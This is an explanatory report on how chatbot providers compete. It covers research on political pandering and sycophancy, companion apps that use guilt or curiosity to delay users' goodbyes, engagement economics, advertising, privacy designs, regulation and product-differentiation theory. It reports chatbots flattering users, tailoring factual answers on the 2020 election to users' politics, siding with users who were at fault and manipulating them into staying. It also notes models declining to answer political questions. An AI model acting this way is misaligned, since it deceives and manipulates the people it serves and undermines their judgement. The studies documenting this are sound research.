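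### ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues at Vanderbilt University tested whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt to a person's politics when the person never states them. A DeepSeek model played the users. Each simulated user had one of five political identities, from progressive activist to right-wing populist, and a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The team ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times in January and February 2026.

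The simulated users argued for their views on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, a paragraph or two at a time, to try to persuade the chatbot. They ended a conversation with one codeword if they decided they had succeeded and another if they decided they never would. The chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60% to 90% of conversations, according to the abstract of *AI Pandering*. Broken down by identity and tone, the share of conversations that ended in agreement ranged from 50% to 98%.

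The team then asked factual questions in the same session. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a clear "no" to more than 85% of centrist and liberal users, but to only 60% to 70% of the most conservative ones. Grok's figure fell from about 75% for liberals to 65% for the most conservative users. When the chatbots hedged, they usually mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that there was no evidence. Their answers hardly varied with the user's politics when the question was whether vaccines do more harm than good. ChatGPT said no almost every time, and Grok did so in roughly 90% of cases or more.

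Recommendations varied more. Grok made 95% of its suggestions of right-wing news outlets to the two conservative groups and 81% of its suggestions of left-wing outlets to the two liberal groups. It recommended the left-wing author Naomi Klein almost exclusively to progressives. ChatGPT made 39% of its recommendations of health-food and vegan restaurants to the most liberal of the five groups, compared with 20% under an even split.

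Grok suggested Fox News to a wider range of users than ChatGPT did, while ChatGPT suggested liberal and centrist outlets more widely. But Grok was no more willing than ChatGPT to agree with conservative arguments, and may have been slightly less willing.

### How much of this is pandering?

The 60% to 90% figure calls for some caution because the simulated users decided for themselves whether they had won. A user instructed to persuade may count a polite concession as a win. Some of their positions were also easy to accept. A chatbot could, without contradicting itself, agree with both the populist, who believed that people have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal, who believed that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety.

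Bisbee and colleagues checked whether the simulated users had drifted towards the chatbot instead, and found that in most combinations users held their position in over 85% of conversations. They describe their estimates as an upper bound, because real people express their politics less clearly than a language model with a script. The ChatGPT model they tested was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already corrected for flattery, so newer versions might adapt less.

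The team looked for the same pattern in 7,674 real political conversations with older ChatGPT models. It scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary in each conversation from −1 for entirely liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker", to +1 for entirely conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points higher. This is weaker evidence than the hedging about the 2020 election, because using someone's own words may be ordinary courtesy, but it does show that some adaptation happens outside the laboratory. The data included no conversations with Grok.

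If both chatbots adapt this much, two Grok users may get answers that differ more from each other than Grok's answers differ from ChatGPT's. A conservative who switches from ChatGPT to Grok gets a different starting point, but ChatGPT was already treating them more sympathetically than it would treat a liberal. Musk's promise of truth is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that answers questions about the 2020 election more confidently when it talks to liberals.

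This finding is compatible with the Financial Times analysis described earlier, which, as Hvylya reports, found that chatbots still drew committed partisans towards the centre when they knew a user's politics. If a chatbot moves from +1 to +4 on a political scale from −10 to +10 because its user is at +8, it has adapted to the user by three points but is still more moderate than they are.

### Newer models adapt in different ways

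Timoneda's experiment on six newer models suggests that Grok and ChatGPT have since become less alike. He fixed the design in advance and ran 7,500 conversations. A simulated user revealed a view on the topic over several messages, then asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for an answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, and the main results held using either model's scores alone.

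In the table, answers on abortion are scored from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The range covers the average answers given to different groups of users. The last column shows the estimated shift, also out of 10, between users who dislike pineapple on pizza and users who like it.

| Model | Answers on abortion that took a position | Range across groups of users | Shift on pineapple pizza |
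|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.8 to 8.4 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.1 to 8.2 | 6.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.7 to 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.1 to 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Mostly moderate | 3.8 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 0% | None | 7.6 |

All six models readily agreed with people about pizza, Grok most of all. On abortion, their answers differed. GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone, moving towards the views of liberals but giving strong conservatives a compromise. When Grok took a position, it agreed with strong conservatives and gave strong liberals a centrist answer. Claude answered strong conservatives 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Several of these averages rest on few answers because the models so often declined to give one.

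Grok was also the only model to shift much on climate change. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, its answers averaged 9.6 for users who had revealed nothing and 6.8 for strong sceptics. Four of the others stayed close to 10 for everyone. No model softened its condemnation of Nazism for a user who sympathised with it.

Timoneda had run the abortion conversations on Grok 3 in February 2026, about when Bisbee and colleagues were testing Grok. When that version answered, it agreed with both sides, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 had stopped agreeing with liberals. The change moved Grok closer to its brand, though it is unclear whether xAI intended it. A chatbot that agrees only with the customers its maker wants to attract is still competing for approval, but from a narrower group.

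Other studies also find that models adapt by different amounts. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian science news agency, describes a "chameleon index" that measures how far models shift when a user states a position. All of the models shifted, with Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano shifting most and a small Llama model least.

Someone using an app may see more or less adaptation than these tests measured. Timoneda reached the three commercial models through their APIs, and *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that sycophancy varies with how a model is accessed. Memory can also let a user's politics affect answers on other subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT political statements through its memory and custom instructions, and its answers to eight questions on unrelated topics shifted to match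 those politics.

### Does flattery bring people back?

Agreeing with users matters commercially only if they reward it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 models take the user's side in personal matters. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not xAI. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in every post chosen, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

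The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half used a version that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and half used a version that did not endorse them.

People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the trait that causes the harm also drives engagement, which gives developers little reason to remove it.

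The evidence for the last step, that people return to a chatbot that agrees with them, is weaker than the evidence for the effect on judgement. Participants said they would return, but the researchers didn't track whether they did. The experiment compared the agreeable chatbot with one that disapproved of what participants had done. It had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. So it shows that people prefer agreement to criticism, but not whether a little more flattery than usual would raise a company's usage numbers.

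*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. The standard model it tested used sycophantic language, but the model's advice still tended to improve people's decisions across a broad set of tasks. Making the model more sycophantic reduced the benefit. The researchers found little evidence that market forces or users' choices make sycophancy more harmful, though they accept that subjects closer to people's identity might be different. Politics, religion and quarrels with a partner are such subjects, and people may choose an ideologically positioned chatbot to discuss them.

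### Apps that delay a goodbye

Companion apps provide the clearest evidence of chatbots keeping people longer than they meant to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested six of them in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In each of 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye. The researchers looked for replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there, such as "You're leaving already?"

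They found such replies in 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used them.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People who got a polite farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other tactics also worked, but less well.

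Curiosity helped explain why people stayed to hear "one more thing." Anger helped explain why they sent more messages after a manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer, and enjoyment explained neither. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of people repeated that they wanted to leave. This fits the definition of extraction unusually well, even if the time extracted was only a minute or so.

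The tactics also carry a commercial risk. In a final experiment, they made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, and needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect. A company that tracks only session length would not see this reaction.

None of the six apps is a general assistant, so the results are weak evidence about ChatGPT or DeepSeek. They are more relevant to Ani, because xAI instructs it to play a codependent character. Nobody seems to have run the same goodbye test on Grok's companions.

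### Does heavy use pay?

One objection is that a flat-fee provider loses money on its heaviest users, since every answer takes computing power. In January 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it more than expected. Anthropic introduced weekly limits for Claude subscribers that August, partly because a few were running its coding tool around the clock.

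If a message costs the provider half a cent, a customer who pays $20 a month and sends 400 messages costs $2 to serve. At 4,000 messages, the same customer costs $20, which leaves no profit. The provider would therefore prefer that this customer renew every month but send fewer messages.

That is a good reason to doubt that every company wants long conversations, but a weaker reason to doubt that they want agreeable chatbots, because flattery may help to keep subscribers even if it doesn't make them use the chatbot for longer. Free users cost money until they subscribe or the provider sells advertising, but a large audience helps a company raise money from investors. Musk's interest in seconds of use makes more sense for a company trying to catch up with ChatGPT than for one that relies on subscriptions.

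### Accident or choice?

Sycophancy may also be an accident of training, and there is good evidence for this. Seven of the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested were open-weight. Someone who runs a Qwen or Mistral model on their own computer gives the developer no extra screen time or subscription income, yet these models flattered people too. Shared training methods explain that better than a shared wish among developers for attention. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also cites early research in which larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer.

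Even if a chatbot's sycophancy began as an accident, it becomes more of a choice once the company has measured it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers in under 6% of cases in a targeted test, down from 14.5% for GPT-4o. Anthropic has published a free tool that other researchers can use to test models for sycophancy and other faults. In August 2025 OpenAI said it judged ChatGPT by whether people got what they came for rather than by time spent, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. The drive for 5% more daily users followed about two months later, so the statement describes only part of what the company wanted.

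xAI measured sycophancy as well and released a model that did worse. Its own documentation put the rate at about 20% for Grok 4.1, up from 7% for Grok 4, while its announcement promoted the new model's emotional intelligence and popularity with users. *Sweet Talkers* mentions a finding that models trained to be warm and empathic become more sycophantic, which may be what happened. It is also a warning for anyone building a sympathetic religious chatbot.

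### How far the pursuit is shared

Nearly all the large providers, whatever their politics, have chatbots that agree with users too much, but fewer deliberately try to increase the time people spend with them. The evidence of a deliberate effort is strongest for xAI, and includes a leaked metric, Ani's instructions and the rise in measured sycophancy. Meta's characters, which start conversations themselves, also look like an attempt to bring people back. OpenAI has wanted people to use its chatbot more often and once released a model that used flattery to get them to do so, but it has since reduced the flattery and has built nothing comparable to Ani.

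The experiments show sycophancy in models from Anthropic and DeepSeek and in Alibaba's Qwen, but they don't show that anyone wanted it. Nobody has measured sycophancy well in Arya or Truth Search AI, so it is unknown whether Arya gives a firmer answer than ChatGPT would to a conservative who argues with it about the 2020 election.

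## What has made some providers differ on advertising, privacy or attention?

Within three weeks in early 2026, OpenAI announced adverts in ChatGPT, Google said it had no plans for them in Gemini, and Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude. None of the three uses politics to market its chatbot, so rivals can differ on commercial questions for reasons other than ideology.

### OpenAI's adverts

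Sam Altman once called advertising a "last resort", according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026). OpenAI began testing adverts on 9 February 2026 with American adults on ChatGPT's free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. An advert appears below an answer when a product matches the subject. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the system uses the current conversation, past chats and the person's responses to earlier adverts.

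This personalisation is on by default, and Christakis found that it also draws on ChatGPT's stored memories if memory is switched on. Someone who mentioned a new baby in March might see an advert for pushchairs in May. Advertisers cannot read the chats, and OpenAI promises that they have no influence on the answers. At launch it also promised to keep adverts away from conversations about health and politics.

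ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced adverts in 31 European countries from late August. By the end of that month, ChatGPT's adverts were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. The last figure may reflect a seasonal peak, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

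OpenAI had forecast $2.5 billion from adverts by the end of 2026, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. OpenAI has reached that figure if it meant an annual rate, but will almost certainly miss it if it meant revenue for the year. Even if adverts had earned at an annual rate of $1 billion from the first day until August, $2 billion until late November and $3 billion since, the total for 2026 would be about $1.3 billion. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion.

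Most advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases. That gives OpenAI more reason to attract people who are about to buy something than to keep everyone talking for longer, so advertising may push ChatGPT towards long sessions less strongly than it has pushed social media. But OpenAI has added many of social media's advertising tools. Advertisers can target custom audiences and install a "pixel", code that reports what people do on the advertiser's website. OpenAI also wants to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

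### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, published on 4 February, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with adverts would consider whether it could sell the user something, as well as what was causing the problem. Anthropic argued that even adverts kept apart from the answers would give it an incentive to increase the time people spend with Claude, although the most useful conversation might be short. It also warned that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on the revenue. ChatGPT's new advertising tools fit that warning, though nobody seems to have shown that adverts have changed its answers.

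Anthropic then spent $8 million on a Super Bowl campaign that mocked chatbots for slipping adverts into personal advice. Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest", according to Fortune (2026). He had a point, since OpenAI had promised to keep adverts separate from advice. He also said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI wanted to reach billions who can't pay for subscriptions. This is a good argument for advertising, because a free service needs funding and $8 a month is a lot in much of the world.

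Anthropic also gives up less revenue by refusing adverts than OpenAI would. It earns money from business contracts and subscriptions, and it has a much smaller free audience to sell to advertisers. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* estimated that Claude's mobile app had earned about $68 million since launch, while ChatGPT's had earned $224 million in January 2026.

Anthropic has kept the pledge so far, but it could still change its policy. If it needs to "revisit this approach", it promises only to be open about its reasons.

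### Google, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google did not have "any plans" for adverts in Gemini, repeating a denial the company had made in December, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Still Not Coming To Gemini (Post ChatGPT Ads Announcement)* (2026). In April Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told an analyst that advertising formats that worked in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, would transfer successfully to the Gemini app, but that Google was "not rushing anything" (Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026)). By late October the app had more than a billion monthly users, and Google's parent company still did not mention Gemini app adverts in its quarterly results, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

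Google already sells adverts in AI Mode and beside the AI summaries in its search results. Mobile Dev Memo's *Gemini in Chrome and Gmail, and Google’s AI distribution conduit* therefore considers it largely irrelevant whether adverts ever reach the Gemini app. It would matter to people who confide in the app, but search advertising can pay for a chatbot without adverts, which helps to explain Google's patience. Google can also earn from Gemini by making the free version less attractive. Since 9 October, free users have had access only to its Flash-Lite model.

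Meta can profit from chats without showing adverts in them. In December 2025 it began using conversations with Meta AI to help choose the posts and adverts people see on Facebook and Instagram.

In August 2025 Elon Musk told advertisers that X would put adverts in Grok's answers, because someone who asks Grok to solve a problem might welcome an advert for the solution. He wanted the money to help pay for xAI's chips. It is unclear how far the company has carried out this plan, though people who use Grok inside X already see adverts on X.

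Incogni rated Grok's iPhone app among the most privacy-friendly of the 12 apps it checked. The ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Meta AI apps, by contrast, used some data to help other companies advertise, according to their disclosures. Grok's rating covers what the app collects and shares, so it doesn't account for the training on chats and on public posts from X.

### Three chatbots built on privacy

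A provider can encrypt a question on its way to the server and encrypt the saved chat afterwards, but the computer that produces the answer has to work on readable text. Lumo, Duck.ai and Confer handle that text differently. The prices in the table date from 2025 and early 2026.

| | Lumo | Duck.ai | Confer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Proton, the Swiss company behind Proton Mail | DuckDuckGo, an American search company | A start-up led by Moxie Marlinspike, who co-founded the messaging app Signal |
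| Models | Open-weight models on servers Proton controls | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral | Open-weight models |
| What technology enforces | Proton cannot read saved chats | Chat history stays on the user's device | Confer cannot read chats, even while the model is answering |
| What rests on trust | Proton keeps no record of the text while answering | DuckDuckGo hides who is asking, and its suppliers delete the text | The sealed hardware works as its makers claim |
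| Price | Free, or $12.99 a month | Free, or $9.99 a month with other services | Free for 20 messages a day, or $35 a month |

Proton encrypts each saved Lumo chat with a key that only the user can unlock. If a court ordered Proton to hand over someone's saved chats, it would receive only scrambled text. But Lumo's server has to decrypt each new question before the model can answer it, and users have to trust Proton's claim that it keeps no copy.

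DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai removes the user's IP address before sending a question to OpenAI or Anthropic, so the request appears to come from DuckDuckGo rather than a particular person. Users who type their own names into the chat still reveal who they are. DuckDuckGo's contracts forbid these companies to train on the text and require them to delete it within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal duties. These exceptions matter because a court can order a supplier to keep logs, as one ordered OpenAI to do in 2025.

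Confer relies the least on promises. The user's device encrypts the question so that only a sealed part of the server's processor, where the model runs, can decrypt it. Before sending anything, the app gets a signed fingerprint of the running software from the server's hardware and compares it with the code Confer has published. If the company secretly added a logging program, the fingerprint would no longer match. This shifts trust from Confer to the chip makers. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from this kind of Intel and AMD hardware but required physical access to the server.

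All three services use models that other companies trained. They are good evidence that a provider can change how it treats users' data while keeping a supplier's model, but the cheapest of the three methods depends most on the supplier's good faith.

Large companies can also process AI requests on sealed servers. Apple has done so for some requests since 2024, and Meta has built something similar for WhatsApp. Christakis wants every provider to offer a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health, with no training on the conversations, no advertising and very little staff access. He argues that most chatbot users today are protected mainly by promises that a company can revise.

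It is unclear how many people use these chatbots. Proton has more than 100 million accounts across all its products, but that total is a poor guide to how many people use Lumo. The three probably have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which has more than a billion each week.

### What the law requires

| Rule | Whom it reaches | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | Any provider that offers its service to people in the EU | A legal basis for using personal data, clear information and, in many cases, a right to object |
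| US Federal Trade Commission orders, September 2025 | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI | Answers to questions about companion chatbots |
| California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026 | Anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in California | Disclosure that it is an AI, a suicide prevention protocol and extra protection for known minors |

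The European law has the widest effect on how providers handle data. Nine of the 13 platforms in Incogni's ranking publish separate privacy information for EU users, which generally brings more transparency or stronger controls. The nine include Grok, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the law reaches companies with very different politics. It also applies to the other four platforms if they serve Europeans. Incogni is not entirely consistent about DeepSeek, because elsewhere it describes DeepSeek's privacy policy as a bare international version.

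A separate document doesn't prove that a company behaves differently, but regulators have forced some companies to do so. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to court over its use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using posts collected between May and August, and later made the commitment permanent. Meta paused a similar plan for Europeans' posts in June 2024, after the same regulator raised concerns. It went ahead a year later, after giving people more notice and an easier way to object.

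When Meta began using AI chats to select adverts, it left out the EU, Britain and South Korea, so people used the same chatbot on different commercial terms depending on where they lived. European law has not kept adverts out of ChatGPT, but OpenAI acknowledges that a user's country affects how much of their wider ChatGPT history it can use to choose adverts.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement, how they use what people tell their chatbots, and how they check for harm to children. Outsiders have had to rely on leaks and experiments to answer these questions. The commission was under Republican control, and it sent the same demand to Musk's company as to OpenAI. But the orders were part of a study, so they require companies to provide information, usually in confidence, and not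 to change their products. None went to Anthropic, Gab or any Chinese company.

California's SB 243 regulates chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. xAI's Ani and Meta's characters fit that description well, and Text With Jesus probably does too. ChatGPT and the ordinary version of Grok are harder to classify. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but people use general assistants for much more than that.

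An operator that knows a user is under 18 must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law has no exception for a chatbot's politics or religion.

California's law still places only weak limits on engagement. An earlier draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent unpredictable rewards and encouragement to use a companion more, but legislators removed that part before passing the bill. The law doesn't require any reminders for an adult who spends all night with Ani, whereas China's rules on human-like services require one every two hours.

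### An outlook and restraint together

Venice is probably the clearest case of a provider that combines a political position with limits on the data it keeps. Erik Voorhees, a libertarian cryptocurrency entrepreneur, launched it in 2024 as a "private and uncensored" alternative to mainstream chatbots. He objects to companies deciding what a model may discuss and recording what people ask it. Venice keeps the chat history in the user's browser and promises not to store conversations on its servers. It said in January 2025 that it had about 450,000 registered users.

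For Voorhees, privacy and freedom from censorship both follow from the belief that neither governments nor companies should supervise what people think about. xAI and Gab use much of the same language about censorship, but xAI trains on users' chats by default, and Gab does not centre its pitch on comparable privacy. Venice's original privacy promise still requires some trust from users, because the computers that run its models have to read their questions. A service that keeps few records and advertises few refusals will also find it harder to notice someone using it to plan a crime.

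Hallow's promise on training and BibleJesus's limits on advertising are smaller examples of restraint, and faith may well be the reason for both. But Bible Chat is also religious and has looser terms, so a religious outlook alone does not predict good ones.

Mistral, which emphasizes European independence, is a partial example among larger companies. Its chatbot Vibe did best in Incogni's ranking but still trains on ordinary customers' chats by default. Its better terms may be due as much to European law as to the company's values.

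Ideological providers that limit how much they compete for users' attention are harder to find. A church could sell a chatbot that ends conversations early and refers people to a priest, but no provider seems to have made that its main selling point.

### How long restraint lasts

Altman described advertising as a last resort in May 2024, 21 months before the first adverts appeared. Anthropic changed its default on training a little over two years after it opened Claude to the public. Google went from "no plans" to discussing which advert formats would suit the Gemini app in only three months, though it has not yet introduced adverts there. Each company was free to change its mind, and Altman and Google had never strictly promised anything.

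Perplexity was one of the first AI companies to sell adverts beside its answers, in late 2024. By February 2026 it was phasing them out because executives worried that users would stop trusting the answers. Perplexity has far fewer users than Google to offer advertisers, so it also had less advertising revenue to lose. Its decision still suggests that commercial pressure does not always favour advertising.

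A company's restraint should last longer when it is hard to reverse. A nonprofit foundation has been Proton's main shareholder since 2024, which makes it difficult for an investor to buy the company and start selling data. Confer could read people's chats only by changing its published software, which outsiders could notice. Anthropic's pledge on adverts has no comparable protection, but the company has publicised it so widely that breaking it would be embarrassing.

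### Whether customers pay for it

People say they dislike having their data used for advertising. In the Consumer Reports survey that Christakis cites, only 5% of respondents found it acceptable for a chatbot company to sell or share health information for purposes such as targeted adverts.

In the week of the Super Bowl, Claude's downloads were 211% higher than in mid-January, while those of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT fell, according to Appfigures. The promise of no adverts probably helped, but it is hard to tell how much, because Anthropic had also released a new model that month and a Super Bowl commercial attracts attention whatever its message. Many people who download an app also never pay for it.

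ChatGPT's share of the questions Americans typed into seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, according to Rijo, citing the research firm Comscore. Comscore did not publish its panel size. ChatGPT began showing adverts during those months, and Gemini had none. But Gemini's models also improved, and Google can promote the app to users of its other products. ChatGPT's worldwide audience kept growing despite its smaller share of American questions.

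Few people pay for a chatbot. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes that in October 2025 ChatGPT had a reported 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers among 800 million weekly users. That is about 4%, and most subscribers presumably wanted better models, since the free version had no adverts yet. Customers on the $8 Go plan now see adverts too. The cheapest plan without adverts, Plus, costs $20 a month in the United States.

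Even at the $3 billion rate, adverts earn OpenAI less than $3 a year for each weekly user. OpenAI would have to charge more than a few dollars a year for an advert-free version of the basic service, because the people who could easily afford it are often the ones advertisers most want to reach. If they switched, OpenAI would lose its most valuable advertising audience.

When OpenAI introduced adverts, it let free users turn them off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. OpenAI knows how many accepted, and that number would be better evidence of what people will give up to avoid adverts than any survey or download chart.

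## Why would firms differ on politics and resemble each other elsewhere?

Grok and ChatGPT have very different brands but the same default on training. Economists have a theory in which rivals differ as much as they can on the characteristic their customers care about most and match on everything else. The theory began with a model of two shops on a street.

### Two shops on a line

In *Stability in Competition* (1929), the economist Harold Hotelling imagined customers spread evenly along a line, such as a town's main street or a transcontinental railway. Two shops sell an identical product. Each customer buys one unit from whichever shop is cheaper after adding the cost of carrying it home, which is proportional to the distance.

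Suppose the first shop stands a little to the left of centre and can't move. Hotelling reasoned that the second shop should open just to its right, because more customers are on that side and the second shop would get all of them. Customers would be better off if the shops stood a quarter and three quarters of the way along the line, because then nobody would travel more than a quarter of its length.

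Distance on the line can represent any quality on which people's tastes differ, such as the sweetness of cider. Hotelling thought the same pressure made Republicans and Democrats imitate each other's platforms, and he complained that "Methodist and Presbyterian churches are too much alike".

Fifty years later, d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse (1979) showed in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* that Hotelling had overlooked how easily a shop can take all of a close neighbour's customers. Suppose the shops are at 0.4 and 0.6 on a line of length 1, with a carrying cost of 1 per unit of distance. By Hotelling's formulas, each charges 1, serves half the customers and earns 0.5. But if one shop cuts its price to just under 0.8, even customers at the other shop's door will switch, and it earns almost 0.8. The other shop would then retaliate, so no pair of prices is stable. When the shops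 are equally far from the centre, stable prices exist only if each is at least 0.25 from it, so the theory can't support Hotelling's claim that shops crowd into the middle.

D'Aspremont and his colleagues then changed one assumption by making the carrying cost grow with the square of the distance, so carrying goods twice as far costs four times as much. With this change, stable prices exist wherever the shops stand, and the shops move to opposite ends of the line.

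A shop that moves towards its rival wins some of the customers between them, but it also makes customers readier to switch over a small difference in price, so both shops have to charge less. If a customer's travel cost is *c* times the squared distance, the loss from lower prices always outweighs the gain from extra customers. When the shops are *d* apart and equally far from the centre, d'Aspremont and colleagues' formulas give a price of *c* × *d* at each shop, so halving the distance between them halves the price.

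### Several characteristics at once

A model that places firms along a single line can't explain why they differ in one respect and match in another. That requires a model with at least two characteristics, which several economists analyzed in the 1990s.

Ansari, Economides and Steckel (1996), in *The Max-Min-Min Principle of Product Differentiation*, gave every customer an ideal product. Suppose that two chatbots can vary in their politics and in how chatty they are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A user whose ideal is (*a*, *b*) and who picks a chatbot at (*x*, *y*) bears a total cost of:

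*w*₁(*a* − *x*)² + *w*₂(*b* − *y*)² + price

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ measure how much users care about politics and about chattiness. The two firms first choose their positions, then set their prices once each knows the other's position.

If *w*₂ is less than about 0.41 times *w*₁, the firms go to opposite political extremes and both choose exactly medium chattiness. If *w*₂ is more than about 2.46 times *w*₁, they go to opposite extremes on chattiness and both choose the political center. In between, either outcome is possible. The firms never go to opposite extremes on both characteristics. Once they are far apart on politics, price competition is already weak, so separating on chattiness as well would gain them little and lose them customers.

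Ansari and colleagues found the same pattern with three characteristics. In their example, chocolate ice cream, brands ranged from no fat to about 22 grams per 100-gram serving, yet nearly all contained about 25 grams of carbohydrates or sugar. Irmen and Thisse's *Competition in Multi-characteristics Spaces* (1998) extended the result to any number of characteristics, provided that buyers care sufficiently more about one than about the others. Its subtitle is "Hotelling Was Almost Right" because his prediction that firms would be alike holds for every characteristic except one.

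The result depends on some strong conditions:

- There are only two firms, and every customer buys from one of them.
- Customers' tastes are spread evenly, and everyone gives each characteristic the same weight.
- Dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance.
- Customers know both products' characteristics and prices.
- Firms care only about profit, and they can change prices more easily than products.

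Ansari and his colleagues acknowledge that the pattern might disappear under other assumptions. They also solved some of the equations numerically. They searched for other equilibria and found none, but did not prove that none exist.

When people played the game, they placed their products closer together than the theory predicts. In *The Max-Min Principle of Product Differentiation* (Mangani and Patelli, 2001), 60 economics students in Trento, Italy, acted as firms. Each could place a product anywhere on a 100-by-100 square and was paid according to profit. In theory, paired students should have ended up 100 apart. They averaged 32 apart in the version closest to the theory, and 24 in a later version that let them change prices more often than positions. The most common distance was zero. Their average price meanwhile fell from about 40 to 17.

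The students changed partners every round and the two characteristics mattered equally to customers, so they had no obvious way to agree which one to differ on. Companies that watch each other for years should find that easier. Still, the experiment suggests that competitors may crowd into the middle even when it costs them money.

### Is politics what matters most?

If politics were the characteristic that mattered most to chatbot users, the theory would predict chatbots at opposite political extremes, but neither Grok nor Arya came out anywhere near the right-wing extreme in The Washington Post's test.

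Most users probably care less about a chatbot's politics than about other things, such as how well it writes code or whether it works with their email. If so, politics is one of the lesser characteristics, on which the theory predicts that firms will choose similar positions near the middle. Google's even-handed Gemini fits this prediction well, as does the preference for unslanted answers in the Free Systems survey. Companies have even less reason to leave the centre if users' tastes cluster there instead of spreading evenly.

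Gab's customers presumably give politics far more weight than the average ChatGPT user does. The model can't represent this difference because it assigns everyone the same weights.

Ansari and his colleagues warn that firms will seem entirely alike to an observer who overlooks the dominant characteristic and entirely different to one who looks only at that characteristic. Comparing Grok's and ChatGPT's slogans would make the two companies seem like opposites, while comparing their training switches would make them seem like copies.

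The theory also gives firms a reason to make customers care more about whatever divides them. In Ansari and his colleagues' model, each firm charges a price equal to the weight customers put on the dominant characteristic. If that weight doubles, both firms' prices and profits double. Ansari and his colleagues suggest that a firm could raise the weight by advertising. Hotelling made a similar point in 1929, when he joked that his two merchants should stop campaigning for better roads and make travel as difficult as possible. If Musk persuades people that a chatbot's politics are vitally important, OpenAI may profit too, from users who now refuse to use Grok.

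### From sameness to harm

In these models, both firms choose the centre of customers' tastes. Suppose users' preferences are spread evenly between having their chats deleted at once and having them kept for a year. Both firms would then keep chats for six months. That is the best single compromise for users, so the theory can explain why rival chatbots have similar terms, but it gives no reason to think the terms are bad.

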